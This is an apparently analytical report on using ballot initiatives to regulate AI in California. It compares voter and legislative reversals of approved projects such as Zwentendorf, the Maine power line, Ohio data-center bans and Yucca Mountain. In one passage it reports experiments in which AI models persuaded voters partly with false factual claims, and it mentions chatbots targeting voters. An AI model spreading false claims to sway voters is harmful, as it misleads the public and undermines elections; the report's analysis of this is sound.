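OpenAI asked the state's Fair Political Practices Commission to investigate Oldham's ties to the technology industry. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that Oldham's stepsister was a senior employee at Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and that his mother was a friend of an entrepreneur who had lost a trademark case to OpenAI. Oldham said that he and his stepsister were not close and that he had written the measures himself, using chatbots for help with legal points. Anthropic denied involvement and said it opposed the measures too.

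Oldham withdrew both proposals in late February, blaming "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". It was reasonable to ask who was behind them, since voters rely on that information. But an investigation is much harder on a citizen without lawyers than on a company, and the prospect of one may discourage others from proposing rules.

The commission would probably have failed anyway. Oldham told Politico that he never planned a serious campaign. The state cleared him to collect signatures only ten weeks before its recommended deadline for the November ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*, the average initiative campaign in 2024 cost nearly $8.5 million, or $15.08 per required signature. That is less than 2% of SB 53's annual revenue threshold for a large developer, but far more than most citizens could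 raise.

The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity also had trouble funding its proposed measure, which called for a state board with the power to reverse OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. In December 2025 its website was still asking Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other billionaires to pay for the campaign. The measure did not reach the ballot either.

### Two child-safety measures become one

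The remaining two initiatives concerned children's use of chatbots and did not regulate frontier development, but they show how companies and campaigners can use the threat of a popular vote. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed the first in October 2025, after Newsom vetoed a bill it had supported. The initiative would have banned minors from using certain chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and let families claim damages. OpenAI filed a competing measure on December 5. Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens' advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* notes that OpenAI's version mostly repeated existing law.

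Both measures contained a clause under which the one with more votes would cancel the other. Common Sense's measure allowed the legislature to amend it by simple majority, while OpenAI's required two-thirds. If OpenAI's measure had won, weaker rules would have replaced stronger ones and been harder to improve.

OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their rival proposals in January 2026. The joint measure would have required companies to estimate users' ages, give parents controls and pay for independent safety audits. It dropped the smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation. It kept OpenAI's two-thirds rule, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*.

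Other child-safety groups objected to the terms. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026) defined severe harm as significant physical injury from suicide attempts, self-harm or threats of violence, which left out psychological harm. John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy told reporters that the two-thirds rule would make it difficult to respond to new dangers in a year or two (LAist, *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). State Senator Steve Padilla welcomed the compromise but wanted legislators to handle it, partly because they would hold public hearings.

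The sponsors withdrew the measure, and the legislature passed SB 1119 instead. Newsom signed it on September 10 with OpenAI's public support, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law requires independent audits and yearly risk assessments, according to Biometric Update's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots*. It therefore kept important parts of the joint initiative, but legislators can amend it by simple majority, which addressed the critics' objection to the two-thirds rule.

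California deliberately allows such bargains. Proponents can withdraw an initiative up to 131 days before the election, even after officials have verified the signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification*. This gives legislators time to offer a compromise. It also gives anyone who can pay for signatures more bargaining power than a group that can only testify at a hearing.

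### Proposition 22 and the escape from a statute

Companies have already used an initiative to exempt themselves from a California law. In 2019 the legislature passed AB 5, which would have classified many drivers for app-based services as employees. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart then backed Proposition 22, which let them treat drivers as independent contractors but guaranteed the drivers some minimum pay and benefits. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the companies spent $200 million, roughly ten times what their opponents spent. The measure passed in November 2020 with 58.6% of the vote.

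Drivers and a union sued to overturn Proposition 22. A trial judge struck it down in 2021, but an appeals court restored most of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024. On the main question, the Supreme Court held that voters can make rules on workers' compensation even though the state constitution gives the legislature power over the subject. The companies also wrote the measure to require approval by seven-eighths of each chamber for most amendments, so six of the 40 senators can block one.

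An AI developer could try the same approach with SB 53. Its initiative might replace the law's safety frameworks and incident reports with a short yearly statement, and require a seven-eighths vote of the legislature to restore them. A later majority could hardly reverse this loosening override without another public vote. The developer could probably afford the campaign. AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), although that money went toward electing candidates.

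Winning the vote would be harder than paying for the signatures. Proposition 22 offered drivers some benefits and appealed to people who used the apps every week, whereas few voters would notice any benefit from weaker incident reporting. The state constitution also limits an initiative to one subject, so a developer could not freely combine the repeal with unrelated popular measures. In 2022 online betting companies spent more than $150 million on an initiative to legalize their business in California, and 82% of voters rejected it after Native American tribes that run casinos paid for a large campaign against it.

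In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), a study of initiatives in several states, the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber found that business groups were much better at defeating measures than at passing their own. If that holds for AI, developers could more easily stop an initiative like Oldham's than repeal SB 53 at the ballot box.

### What polls say about AI rules

In an AP-NORC survey published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. But a person can hold that opinion and still dislike every law that would slow AI down. If a quarter of the 64% opposed a particular initiative, and nobody else supported it, the initiative would get 48% of the vote and fail.

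Answers become more divided when the question is more specific. In a 2025 poll of Californians reported by Klaus and colleagues, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about family members using AI for social companionship, and 43% were not concerned. They interpreted this as no clear mandate in either direction, just before two child-safety initiatives on the subject were due to collect signatures.

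The wording of a poll question can also reverse the result. In 2024, pollsters asked Californians about SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed and which was stricter than its successor, SB 53. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favors regulation, described safety tests and liability for catastrophic harm, and found about 70% support. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described potential fines of tens of millions of dollars for small startups that failed to carry out orders from state bureaucrats, and found 28% support. Voters in a real campaign would hear both descriptions, so neither poll is a good forecast.

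Klaus and colleagues add that Californians who are unsure about an initiative tend to vote no and keep the existing law. This works against any initiative, whether it tightens AI rules or loosens them. In a referendum, the same tendency used to work against the new law, because a "no" vote overturned it. The current ballot labels, "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law", may reduce that effect.

The gap between polls and votes also matters for proposals that would lift a ban on superintelligence only with "strong public buy-in", because a government that measured buy-in with a survey could reach a different conclusion from one that held a binding vote.

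### Can voters judge an AI law?

Oldham's initiative was 28 pages long, and a voter could easily have missed its technical flaws. Until the commission adopted its own definition, a gain of at least 20% on any of four standard tests would have counted as expanding a model's capabilities. But leading models already scored above 85% on all four, so they could not gain 20% without exceeding 100%. The measure had other triggers, including one for larger training runs, and the commission could have chosen newer tests. Still, an expert at a legislative hearing might have spotted the problem in time to fix it, whereas nobody can edit an initiative once it is on the ballot.

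Voters do not need to understand every clause of a measure if they know who supports it and why. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated, competing insurance initiatives. The political scientist Arthur Lupia surveyed Los Angeles County voters as they left the polls. In a 1994 article, he reported that people who knew little about the measures, but knew which ones the insurance industry supported, voted much like the best-informed people. The industry spent over $60 million, and the only measure to pass was one it opposed.

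This shortcut works best when the interests are obvious. Both OpenAI and a leading children's group supported the merged child-safety measure, so a voter who distrusted one and trusted the other would have learned little from the endorsements. AI companies also disagree with each other about regulation, so "the industry's position" is a less useful guide than it was for insurance.

Swiss voters have voted twice on a technical law about electronic identity cards. In March 2021, 64.4% rejected a version that would have let private companies issue the cards. Voters had clearly objected to private issuers, so Parliament rewrote the law to make the government the issuer, and 50.4% accepted the new version in September 2025. The second vote came more than four years after the first, and a frontier AI rule could be out of date after that long.

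AI may also change the campaigns. David Altman (2026), in *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, warns that chatbots will make initiatives cheaper to draft, direct volunteers to the people most likely to sign, and give each voter a different argument. Voters would no longer debate the same claims, and a well-funded group could create thousands of fake supporters. Measures about AI add a conflict of interest, because a company targeted by a proposed rule could also supply the chatbot that voters ask about it.

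Oldham's experience supports only part of this. Chatbots helped him, an amateur, write a detailed legal text, but they did not get him half a million signatures or the millions of dollars that professional signature collectors charge.

The evidence on persuasion is stronger. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had an AI model talk with Massachusetts residents about a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. The conversations shifted support substantially. In related experiments on elections, the models persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of it false. But the effect on an actual result might be much smaller. The participants had agreed to take part in a study and heard from one side at a time, while during a campaign many people would ignore the chatbot and opponents could use one too.

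Altman proposes labels on AI-generated political material, penalties for fake grassroots campaigns, and a compulsory period of debate between qualification and the vote. He concedes that newer models can remove some labels. California initiatives must qualify at least 131 days before the election, which already allows more than four months for debate. A veto referendum, in which voters decide whether to keep a law, can qualify just 31 days before the election, which leaves much less time to expose false claims about the law.

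## Approved projects that voters stopped

Voters have not yet voted on a frontier AI law, but they have often decided whether large projects that authorities had approved should go ahead. In Austria, California and Maine, they voted to stop energy projects after the owners had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them. In November 2026, residents of dozens of American towns voted to restrict data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models. All these votes tightened the limits on builders. The Austrian and Californian decisions lasted, but the power line that Maine voters rejected now delivers electricity.

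### Zwentendorf, a finished plant that never opened

Austria's parliament unanimously ordered a nuclear power plant in the 1960s. Construction of a 692-megawatt reactor began in April 1972 at Zwentendorf, on the Danube upstream of Vienna. The owner, a joint company of several Austrian electricity suppliers, had finished it by 1978 at an initial cost of about 5.2 billion schillings.

Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat, wanted support from the conservative opposition before starting the reactor. He failed to get it, according to the House of Austrian History's *1974–1978*. A referendum would let his party avoid taking sole responsibility for the start-up, according to Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998). Austrians could not force a referendum by petition, since only a majority in parliament could call one. The government expected to win.

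The ballot asked whether a law allowing the peaceful use of nuclear power, and in particular the start-up of Zwentendorf, should take effect. On November 5, 1978, 50.47% voted no, on a turnout of 64%. The margin was 30,068 votes, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched sides. Some voters may have been voting on Kreisky rather than the plant. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which encouraged conservatives to campaign against the plant.

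Parliament then went further than the referendum required. On December 15 it unanimously banned nuclear power, according to Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation group. The law, as reproduced by the legal database JUSLINE, forbids building a nuclear power plant in Austria or starting an existing one.

The ban was an ordinary statute that a later parliament could have repealed, and the plant's owner hoped it would. Nonument's *Nuclear Power Plant Zwentendorf* reports that the owner kept the plant and its 200 employees ready until 1985. Kreisky and the next government both looked for ways to start it. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 ended those plans, and in 1999 Austria wrote the ban into its constitution. The narrow referendum kept the reactor closed for the first seven years, but Chernobyl probably did more to make the decision permanent.

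The owner also demanded about 7.2 billion schillings from the state, arguing that the ban amounted to expropriation. VfGH (1983), a ruling of Austria's Constitutional Court, found no violation of the right to property, because the ban closed off only one way of producing energy. OGH (1985), a ruling of the country's highest civil court, held that the ban restricted property but did not expropriate it. The judges added that opposition to nuclear power among part of the population could help show that the restriction served the general interest. The project cost 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion, including years of maintenance. The public bore most of the loss, since it owned most of the Austrian electricity industry at the time.

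### Rancho Seco, closed by its owners

The Sacramento Municipal Utility District, a public utility whose customers elect its board, built the Rancho Seco reactor southeast of Sacramento for $375 million. The reactor began commercial operation in April 1975 under a federal license. Over its lifetime, it produced less than 40% of the electricity it could have. After a control-system failure in December 1985 cooled the reactor too quickly, the utility kept it shut for 27 months and spent about $400 million on repairs and improvements. Customers' bills rose steeply.

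In June 1988 local voters narrowly rejected immediate closure and gave the plant a trial period instead. On June 6, 1989, 53.4% voted against letting the utility continue to operate it. The board, which had promised to follow the result, shut the reactor down the next day, although its license had almost two decades left.

The voters could close the reactor without revoking that license, because a license permits an owner to run a reactor but does not require it to, and the voters of Sacramento were in effect the owners. A state ban based on the reactor's safety would have faced a serious legal challenge, because federal law reserves nuclear safety to federal regulators. Nobody could sue the voters for compensation on the utility's behalf, because the utility had accepted their decision.

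The same people also bore the loss. They gave up a plant they had paid for, and their utility had to buy replacement power and dismantle the reactor, but they stopped paying for repairs. Most of the site was clear by 2009, though the used fuel is still there. The utility has since built solar arrays and a gas-fired plant next to it, and by 2020 gas was its largest source of electricity.

The trial period let voters see how the repaired reactor performed before deciding, which gave them better evidence than most referendums provide. Their verdict also fits the results in Maine, where voters three times in the 1980s rejected closing Maine Yankee, a privately owned reactor with a better operating record.

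### Stuttgart 21, where voters let the work go on

The German state of Baden-Württemberg held a similar vote on Stuttgart 21, a project to replace the city's railway terminus with an underground through station. The state, the city and the national railway, Deutsche Bahn, signed the financing agreement in 2009, and work began in February 2010. In September 2010, police injured more than a hundred people while clearing protesters from a park that builders needed. The following spring, the Greens, who opposed the station, won control of the state government in coalition with the Social Democrats, who supported it. The two parties agreed to put the project to a public vote.

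On November 27, 2011, voters considered a bill that would have required the state to use its rights to withdraw from the financing agreement, so a "yes" was a vote against the station. To pass, the bill needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least a third of all eligible voters. On a turnout of 48.3%, 58.9% voted no and 41.1% voted yes. A majority in Stuttgart also voted no.

The money already committed probably influenced the vote. Deutsche Bahn estimated that cancellation would cost about €1.5 billion, while opponents estimated about €350 million. Voters also had to rely on a construction budget of around €4.1 billion, but the estimate has since passed €11 billion. In November 2025, Deutsche Bahn abandoned its plan to open part of the station in December 2026.

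The opponents might not have stopped the project even if they had won the vote. The state had promised up to €930 million but did not own the project, and Deutsche Bahn could have disputed the state's right to withdraw. The Green premier, Winfried Kretschmann, accepted the result and allowed the work to continue. The referendum ended most of the political conflict, even though voters had poor information about the price.

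### The Maine power line

The New England Clean Energy Connect is a 145-mile power line that brings Canadian hydropower through Maine to customers in Massachusetts. Its most disputed section required a new corridor through about 53 miles of forest. Maine voters neither owned nor financed the project, so they could only change the law.

*NECEC Transmission LLC v. Bureau of Parks and Lands* (Stanfill, 2022), the chief justice's opinion for Maine's supreme court, lists the approvals for the transmission line. The Public Utilities Commission unanimously certified in May 2019 that the public needed the line, and the supreme court upheld the certificate in March 2020. State environmental regulators and the US Army Corps of Engineers also issued permits. The federal energy department issued the last permit for the whole project on January 14, 2021, and clearing began four days later.

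Opponents had already tried to stop the line by initiative, but the court struck down that measure in 2020, before the November election, because it directly ruled on the validity of the project's certificate. The judges reasoned that legislation has to set rules, and that courts decide whether a particular certificate is valid. The opponents therefore wrote a general law and began collecting signatures again on October 30, 2020.

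The new measure banned large transmission lines in the Upper Kennebec region, which the corridor crossed, and required the legislature's approval for such lines elsewhere in Maine. It covered the project without naming it, by applying to any line on which construction had not begun by September 16, 2020, four months before the clearing started. It also required a two-thirds vote of the legislature for lines on public land, retroactive to 2014.

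The two sides spent more than $90 million on the campaign, according to NHPR's *A decade in the making, clean energy power line for New England* (2026). The opponents included local environmentalists and energy companies that would compete with the imported power. NEPM's *CMP's new Maine power line starts delivering power to New England* (2026) reports that NextEra, which owns a nuclear plant in New Hampshire, was among the opponents' backers. On November 2, 2021, 59% of voters approved the measure. By then the developer had cleared 124 miles of corridor and spent nearly $450 million, about 43% of the expected cost.

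The developer sued the next day. Later that month the state suspended the project's environmental permit, which kept construction halted while the case continued. A trial judge refused to block the new law, but in August 2022 the supreme court held that the law could not apply to the project's certificate if the developer had acquired a vested right to build. The court sent the case back for a trial on whether the developer had acquired that right.

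### What a builder must do to gain a vested right

A vested right protects a builder who has relied on a valid permit from a later change in the law. Courts had long used the idea in disputes over local zoning. Maine's supreme court now extended it to large infrastructure and set three conditions:

1. The builder holds a final permit that no court can still review.
2. The law then changes in a way that would cancel or substantially limit the right to do what the permit allows.
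3. The builder has already spent substantial sums in good faith on the permitted work. It must have relied on the permit, spent the money before the law changed, and followed a schedule that it did not create or speed up in order to obtain a vested right.

The last condition is meant to stop a developer from speeding up construction to get ahead of a vote. Suppose a company receives a final permit in March and has a contract to start building in September. Voters approve a retroactive ban in November. If the company started in September and had spent a third of its budget by the vote, it would probably have a vested right. If it had moved the start to May only because a petition was gathering support, it would lose that protection, even though it had built more by November. It would also lose the protection if opponents were still appealing the permit, because it would have been building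 at its own risk.

The developer could act in good faith without waiting to see whether the petition against the line succeeded. The state argued that the developer knew in January 2021 that opponents were collecting signatures. The court replied that nobody yet knew whether the petition would succeed, so the possibility of a new law was too remote. It contrasted this with an earlier case in which a developer submitted a revised plan after a town had voted to change its zoning but before the change took effect.

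The court also held that once a right has vested, the reasons for the new law are irrelevant, rejecting the state's argument that any rational purpose would be enough. Maine's law differs most from Austria's on this point, since Austrian courts accepted that the general interest could justify stopping a completed plant without compensation. Neither dispute ended in a compromise that let the vote stand and reimbursed the owner. That would have respected the public's decision and the builder's reliance on its permits, but taxpayers would have had to pay.

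The protection covered only the certificate that the initiative affected, so the developer still needed its other permits. The initiative remains law and applies to new transmission lines in Maine.

At the trial in April 2023, opponents argued that the developer had rushed construction to defeat the referendum, while the developer said it had kept to a schedule set years earlier (Associated Press, 2023). The jury decided 9–0 for the developer in less than three hours (Vermont Public, 2023). National Law Review's *Due Process, Retroactive Laws, and Vested Rights in Development Projects*, written by one of the developer's lawyers, confirms that the judgment can no longer be appealed. The supreme court had separately upheld the lease for a one-mile stretch across public land.

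The line entered service on January 16, 2026, at a final cost of $1.65 billion. NHPR attributes an increase of more than $500 million to the year-and-a-half interruption and says that Massachusetts electricity customers will pay it. They should still save money overall, but the state expects only about $18 to $20 per household a year.

The line has not worked as smoothly as its supporters promised. NHPR's *Maine power line interruptions spark legal battle between Hydro Quebec, Mass. utilities* (2026) reports that deliveries stopped during a severe cold spell a few days after the line opened. In September 2026 three Massachusetts utilities sued the supplier, Hydro-Québec, for $40 million. Hydro-Québec said it had needed the power at home and sued the utilities for about $50 million in unpaid bills. An analyst at the Acadia Center, an energy nonprofit, told the station that the line was still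 largely delivering clean power. There was some basis for the voters' doubts about the line's benefits, which the courts never had to consider.

### Data centers on the ballot in November 2026

Most of the data center votes came earlier in a project's life. On November 3, 2026, voters across the country approved 44 local measures restricting data centers, according to a Rosebud Consulting count reported in Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a measure that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

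Ohio had 21 of these local questions, more than any other state, and voters decided against data centers on every one. Eleven were bans, which passed with an average of about 73% of the vote, according to WOWO's *Data Center Industry Reassesses Ohio After Voters Reject 21 Local Ballot Measures*. The table gives examples from WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), which used unofficial results.

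| Place | Question | Result | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | Ban data centers above 25 megawatts? | 79% yes | No new ones above the limit |
| Upper Sandusky | Ban all data centers? | 77% yes | No new ones of any size |
| Grove City | Require a citywide vote on any development that covers at least 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day? | 54.6% yes | Voters decide on each project |
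| Wilmington | Keep four zoning changes opening more than 500 acres to light industry? | At least 79% no on each | The land stays rural residential |
| Ashville | Keep the village's agreement with the developer EdgeConneX on two buildings? | 82% no | The agreement loses its approval |
| Monroeville | Allow data centers? (advisory) | 87% no | None |

The Wilmington and Ashville votes were full overrides because they undid decisions that local officials had already made. Most of the bans restrict what developers can propose next. They are also hard to undo because most of them amended a city charter, which an Ohio council cannot change without another public vote. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reports that one Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that it too can be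 lifted early only by another public vote.

Projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely proceed, according to WVXU. In *Gibson v. City of Oberlin* (1960), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a city must judge a building permit application by the zoning rules in force when the owner applied. A developer in Ohio may therefore be protected from a new zoning rule before starting construction, while Maine's test requires substantial spending first.

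Voters in Piqua banned data centers above 25 megawatts with 67% of the vote and removed three city commissioners, including the mayor. The recalls followed the commissioners' approval of a Meta data center in November 2025, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities with ballot*. Removing the officials does not in itself cancel the approval, but it gives officials elsewhere a strong reason to consult residents before approving a project.

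In Upper Sandusky, the ban came in time to affect a proposal worth nearly $1 billion. Smartland Energy planned a 150-megawatt gas plant that would sell power to a data center next door. The data center had no confirmed operator and still needed the city's approval, so the company had little basis for claiming a vested right to have it built. Smartland said it respected the vote and would take time to evaluate it.

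These margins probably exaggerate opposition in Ohio as a whole. In a statewide poll by Ohio Northern University in October, 55% of adults opposed data centers in their communities, while the bans won an average of 73% of the vote. Petitions tend to succeed where residents are already angry, often about a particular proposal. A statewide vote would include many people who expect no data center nearby and might welcome the tax revenue. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce estimates that the industry contributed $9.1 billion to the state's economy in 2025 and supported 69,600 jobs, including construction work.

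The campaign group Conserve Ohio wants a 2027 vote on a constitutional amendment that would ban data centers above 25 megawatts. One of its organizers estimated in mid-November that it had about 150,000 signatures, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). It will need more than 459,000 valid signatures, up from 413,387, because the requirement rises with turnout in the election for governor.

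An Ohio amendment would be stronger than Maine's initiative. Maine voters passed a statute, so the state's constitution could override it. The amendment would rank equally with the property protections in Ohio's constitution, so a developer with a half-built data center might have to rely on the US Constitution instead. It requires compensation when government takes property, but federal courts do not always treat a new restriction on land as a taking.

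### Why some votes lasted

How far construction had progressed does not explain the results. Austrians stopped a completed plant and Sacramento closed a running one, while Maine failed to stop a line even though the developer had spent less than half the budget.

| Project | Owner | Who bore the main cost of the vote | Did the vote stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwentendorf | Mostly public electricity suppliers | The suppliers, and through them the Austrian public | Yes |
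| Rancho Seco | The voters' own utility | The same voters, as customers | Yes |
| Maine power line | A private company | Electricity customers in Massachusetts | Only for a year and a half |

Ownership of the projects explains more. Sacramento's utility could obey its voters. Austria's parliament had unanimously supported the ban, and the state and provinces, which were parliament's political base, controlled most of the companies that lost money. The Maine developer answered to private shareholders, so it had a strong reason to sue. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of ownership from that of differences in the law. Zwentendorf's owner did sue, and it lost because Austrian courts gave less protection to money spent under an earlier policy.

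Timing mattered most in Maine, where the law did protect money the developer had already spent. A drafting mistake invalidated the opponents' first initiative. If that initiative had been valid and had passed in November 2020, the developer would not yet have cleared any land and would have had a much weaker claim to a vested right. The mistake gave the developer another year, during which it spent most of the $450 million. In Ohio, the referendums on zoning and on the EdgeConneX agreement avoided this problem by challenging approvals that developers needed before they could build.

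Voters found the choice easier to understand when it concerned a named site. Austrians knew which reactor a "no" would keep closed, and Sacramento's voters knew Rancho Seco from their electricity bills. The Maine measure had to describe its target indirectly because the court had rejected an order aimed at the project's certificate, but after a $90 million campaign voters still understood what it was for. However, a vote on one site can move a project instead of stopping it. A company that loses its land in Wilmington can look for another town, which is one reason Conserve Ohio wants a rule for the whole state.

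Voters who stop an approved project do not always bear the loss. In Sacramento they did, so they had good reason to compare the cost of closing the reactor with the cost of keeping it. Maine voters could reject the line knowing that Massachusetts had agreed to pay for it. They were protecting their own forest, which Massachusetts customers did not have to live beside. But the delay added more than $500 million to the bills of Massachusetts customers, who had no vote on it.

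## Approved projects that legislatures and courts stopped or revived

Legislatures and courts also stop approved projects and revive stopped ones. A legislature can cancel a project by law, or refuse to fund it, which stops the work but leaves the approval in place. If a court has halted a project, the legislature can revive it by changing the law so that the ruling no longer applies. Congress has used all three methods since the 1970s. In Britain, a court stopped a third runway at Heathrow Airport in 2020, and a higher court revived it ten months later.

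### Nevada's veto over Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act, which became law in January 1983, made the federal government responsible for burying used fuel from nuclear power plants. Any state selected for the burial site was likely to object, so Congress set the rules for objections before a site was chosen.

In 1986 the Energy Department recommended sites in Texas, Washington State and Nevada for detailed study. All three met strong local opposition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*. A year later Congress dropped every candidate except Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which weakened the original plan to compare several sites on scientific grounds.

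Nevada kept its right to object. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, the procedure has four steps:

1. The president recommends the site to Congress. If the state does nothing for 60 days, the designation takes effect.
2. Within that time, the state's governor or legislature can send Congress a notice of disapproval.
3. The notice defeats the site unless Congress passes a resolution approving it, and the resolution becomes law, within 90 days. Days when either chamber is away for more than three days do not count.
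4. The resolution has fixed wording. Committees lose control of it after 60 days, and debate cannot last more than ten hours in the Senate or two in the House. A simple majority in each chamber is enough.

This reverses the default in the Congressional Review Act, under which a regulation survives if Congress does nothing. If Congress had not acted on Nevada's notice, the veto would have stood. But because debate was limited, Nevada's senators could not filibuster the resolution.

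President George W. Bush recommended the Yucca Mountain site in February 2002. By then the government had studied it for 12 years at a cost of $6.8 billion, according to Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham, as reported by PBS (2002). Governor Kenny Guinn sent his notice of disapproval on April 8. The House passed a resolution to override it by 306 votes to 117 on May 8. On July 9 the Senate voted 60–39 to take up the resolution, with 15 Democrats joining 45 Republicans, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Senate Vote Allows Yucca Mountain Project to Proceed* (2002). The Senate then passed the resolution by voice vote, and Bush signed it on July 23.

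Nevada's veto would have tightened the limits on the project, but Congress overrode it about three months later. The vote allowed the Energy Department to apply to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a license but did not authorize construction. Both agencies needed funding from Congress every year.

### How Yucca Mountain lost its funding

Nevada had more success opposing the project through the budget than through its veto. Harry Reid, one of its senators, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama promised during his 2008 presidential campaign to abandon the site. The Congressional Research Service reports that funding fell from $572 million in fiscal year 2005 to $288 million in 2009 and about $197 million in 2010. Congress has appropriated nothing for the project since then.

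The Energy Department submitted its license application in June 2008. In 2010, under Obama, it tried to withdraw the application, but the commission's licensing board refused because the statute required a decision. The executive could not formally cancel the project without Congress, so it closed the office that ran the project. In 2011 the commission suspended its review, citing a lack of money.

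South Carolina and Washington, which were storing nuclear waste while they waited for a permanent site, asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to make the commission continue its review. The court agreed, two to one, in *In re Aiken County* (2013). The commission still had at least $11.1 million from earlier years, but it argued that Congress had shown it wanted the review to end when it cut the budget. Judge Brett Kavanaugh replied that "Congress speaks through the laws it enacts", and no law had ended the review. An agency therefore had to keep working until its money ran out, even if it expected to receive no more.

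Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the court was ordering "a useless thing". The commission had requested $99.1 million for the last year in which it expected the case to proceed, and it still had 288 disputed points to resolve. Kavanaugh was right that an agency should not be free to drop a legal duty because it predicts what Congress will do next, but the money did not pay for a decision, as Garland had expected.

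It paid for some useful work. In January 2015 the commission's staff concluded that the application met the safety rules but that the Energy Department still lacked the necessary land and water rights. Nevada officials had refused the permanent water rights in 2000. The staff also completed a groundwater study in 2016, but the license hearing never resumed.

Later attempts to restart the project failed too. President Trump requested $120 million for it in his first budget, and in 2018 the House voted 340–72 for a bill to move it forward, but the Senate did not pass the bill or provide the money. The second Trump administration has abandoned the site. *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration chose five states as candidates to store the waste, which now exceeds 95,000 metric tons.

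Yet Congress has never repealed its approval. In August 2026 Nevada's two senators were still proposing a bill to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently (Portuondo, 2026, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*). The lack of a decision has cost the government billions of dollars in damages, paid to power companies because it did not begin collecting their waste in 1998 as promised. The companies store the waste near their reactors instead, so refusing to fund the project protected Nevada but left the hazard in other states.

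### Canceling the Super Collider through the budget

The Superconducting Super Collider, planned for a 54-mile ring tunnel south of Dallas, would have been the world's largest particle accelerator. Congress ended it in October 1993, after the project had spent about $2 billion, and nobody has revived it. The collider lost its annual funding, as Yucca Mountain did, but Congress also terminated the collider project by law.

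Early estimates of the project's cost were a little over $4 billion. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Federal Research* (June 1993) that the total would exceed $11 billion, up from the Energy Department's 1991 estimate of $8.25 billion. Congress caused some of the increase by limiting what the project could spend each year. This stretched out the construction schedule, which GAO expected to add between $1.6 billion and $2.4 billion. Opponents could then cite the higher total as a reason to cancel the project.

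Support in the House fell as the price rose. A motion to end the project in 1991 failed by 165 votes to 251, according to the American Physical Society's *October 1993*. The House voted 232–181 to end it in 1992 and 280–150 in 1993, but the Senate wanted to continue both times. Negotiators from the two chambers restored the money in 1993. On October 19 the House sent the negotiators' bill back by 282 votes to 143, and the Senate then agreed to end the project.

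The House in effect vetoed the collider on its own. The Supreme Court had held in *Chadha* that a single chamber cannot cancel an executive decision. But both chambers must approve government spending, so the House could stop the collider by refusing to fund it, even if the Senate disagreed.

The new bill provided $640 million "to be used only to orderly terminate" the project, as quoted in AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993). Contractors' employees could receive up to 90 days' pay after notice of dismissal. GAO found that the Energy Department had $735 million for the shutdown, including money left from earlier years. The department had warned, however, that the cost might reach $1.1 billion. Texas, which had helped pay for the collider, demanded a refund of $539 million.

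GAO's *Federal Research* (1994) attributes the collider's cancellation to rising costs, repeated reports of poor management, and concern about the federal budget. The $2 billion already spent was gone whichever way Congress voted, so the relevant comparison was between the benefits of a finished collider and the roughly $9 billion still needed to complete it, minus the cost of closing it down.

### The Supreme Court stops the Tellico Dam

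The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River in 1967. The reservoir was supposed to encourage development along its shores, provide recreation and control floods. Power was a minor benefit. The dam had no generators, and Dingle's *The Flooding of an American Canaan* calculates from TVA's figures that water sent to a nearby power station would support 22 megawatts, less than a tenth of one percent of TVA's capacity. The reservoir would also flood good farmland and Cherokee archaeological sites.

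In August 1973 a biologist found a new species in the river, a three-inch perch called the snail darter. Congress passed the Endangered Species Act that December. Section 7 required every federal agency to ensure that its projects did not threaten an endangered species or destroy its critical habitat. The government listed the snail darter as endangered in 1975 and found that the reservoir would destroy its only known habitat.

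Local opponents sued. A trial judge agreed that the dam would harm the fish but refused to stop a project that was about 80% complete. An appeals court then ordered TVA to stop, and on June 15, 1978, the Supreme Court upheld that order by six votes to three in *TVA v. Hill*.

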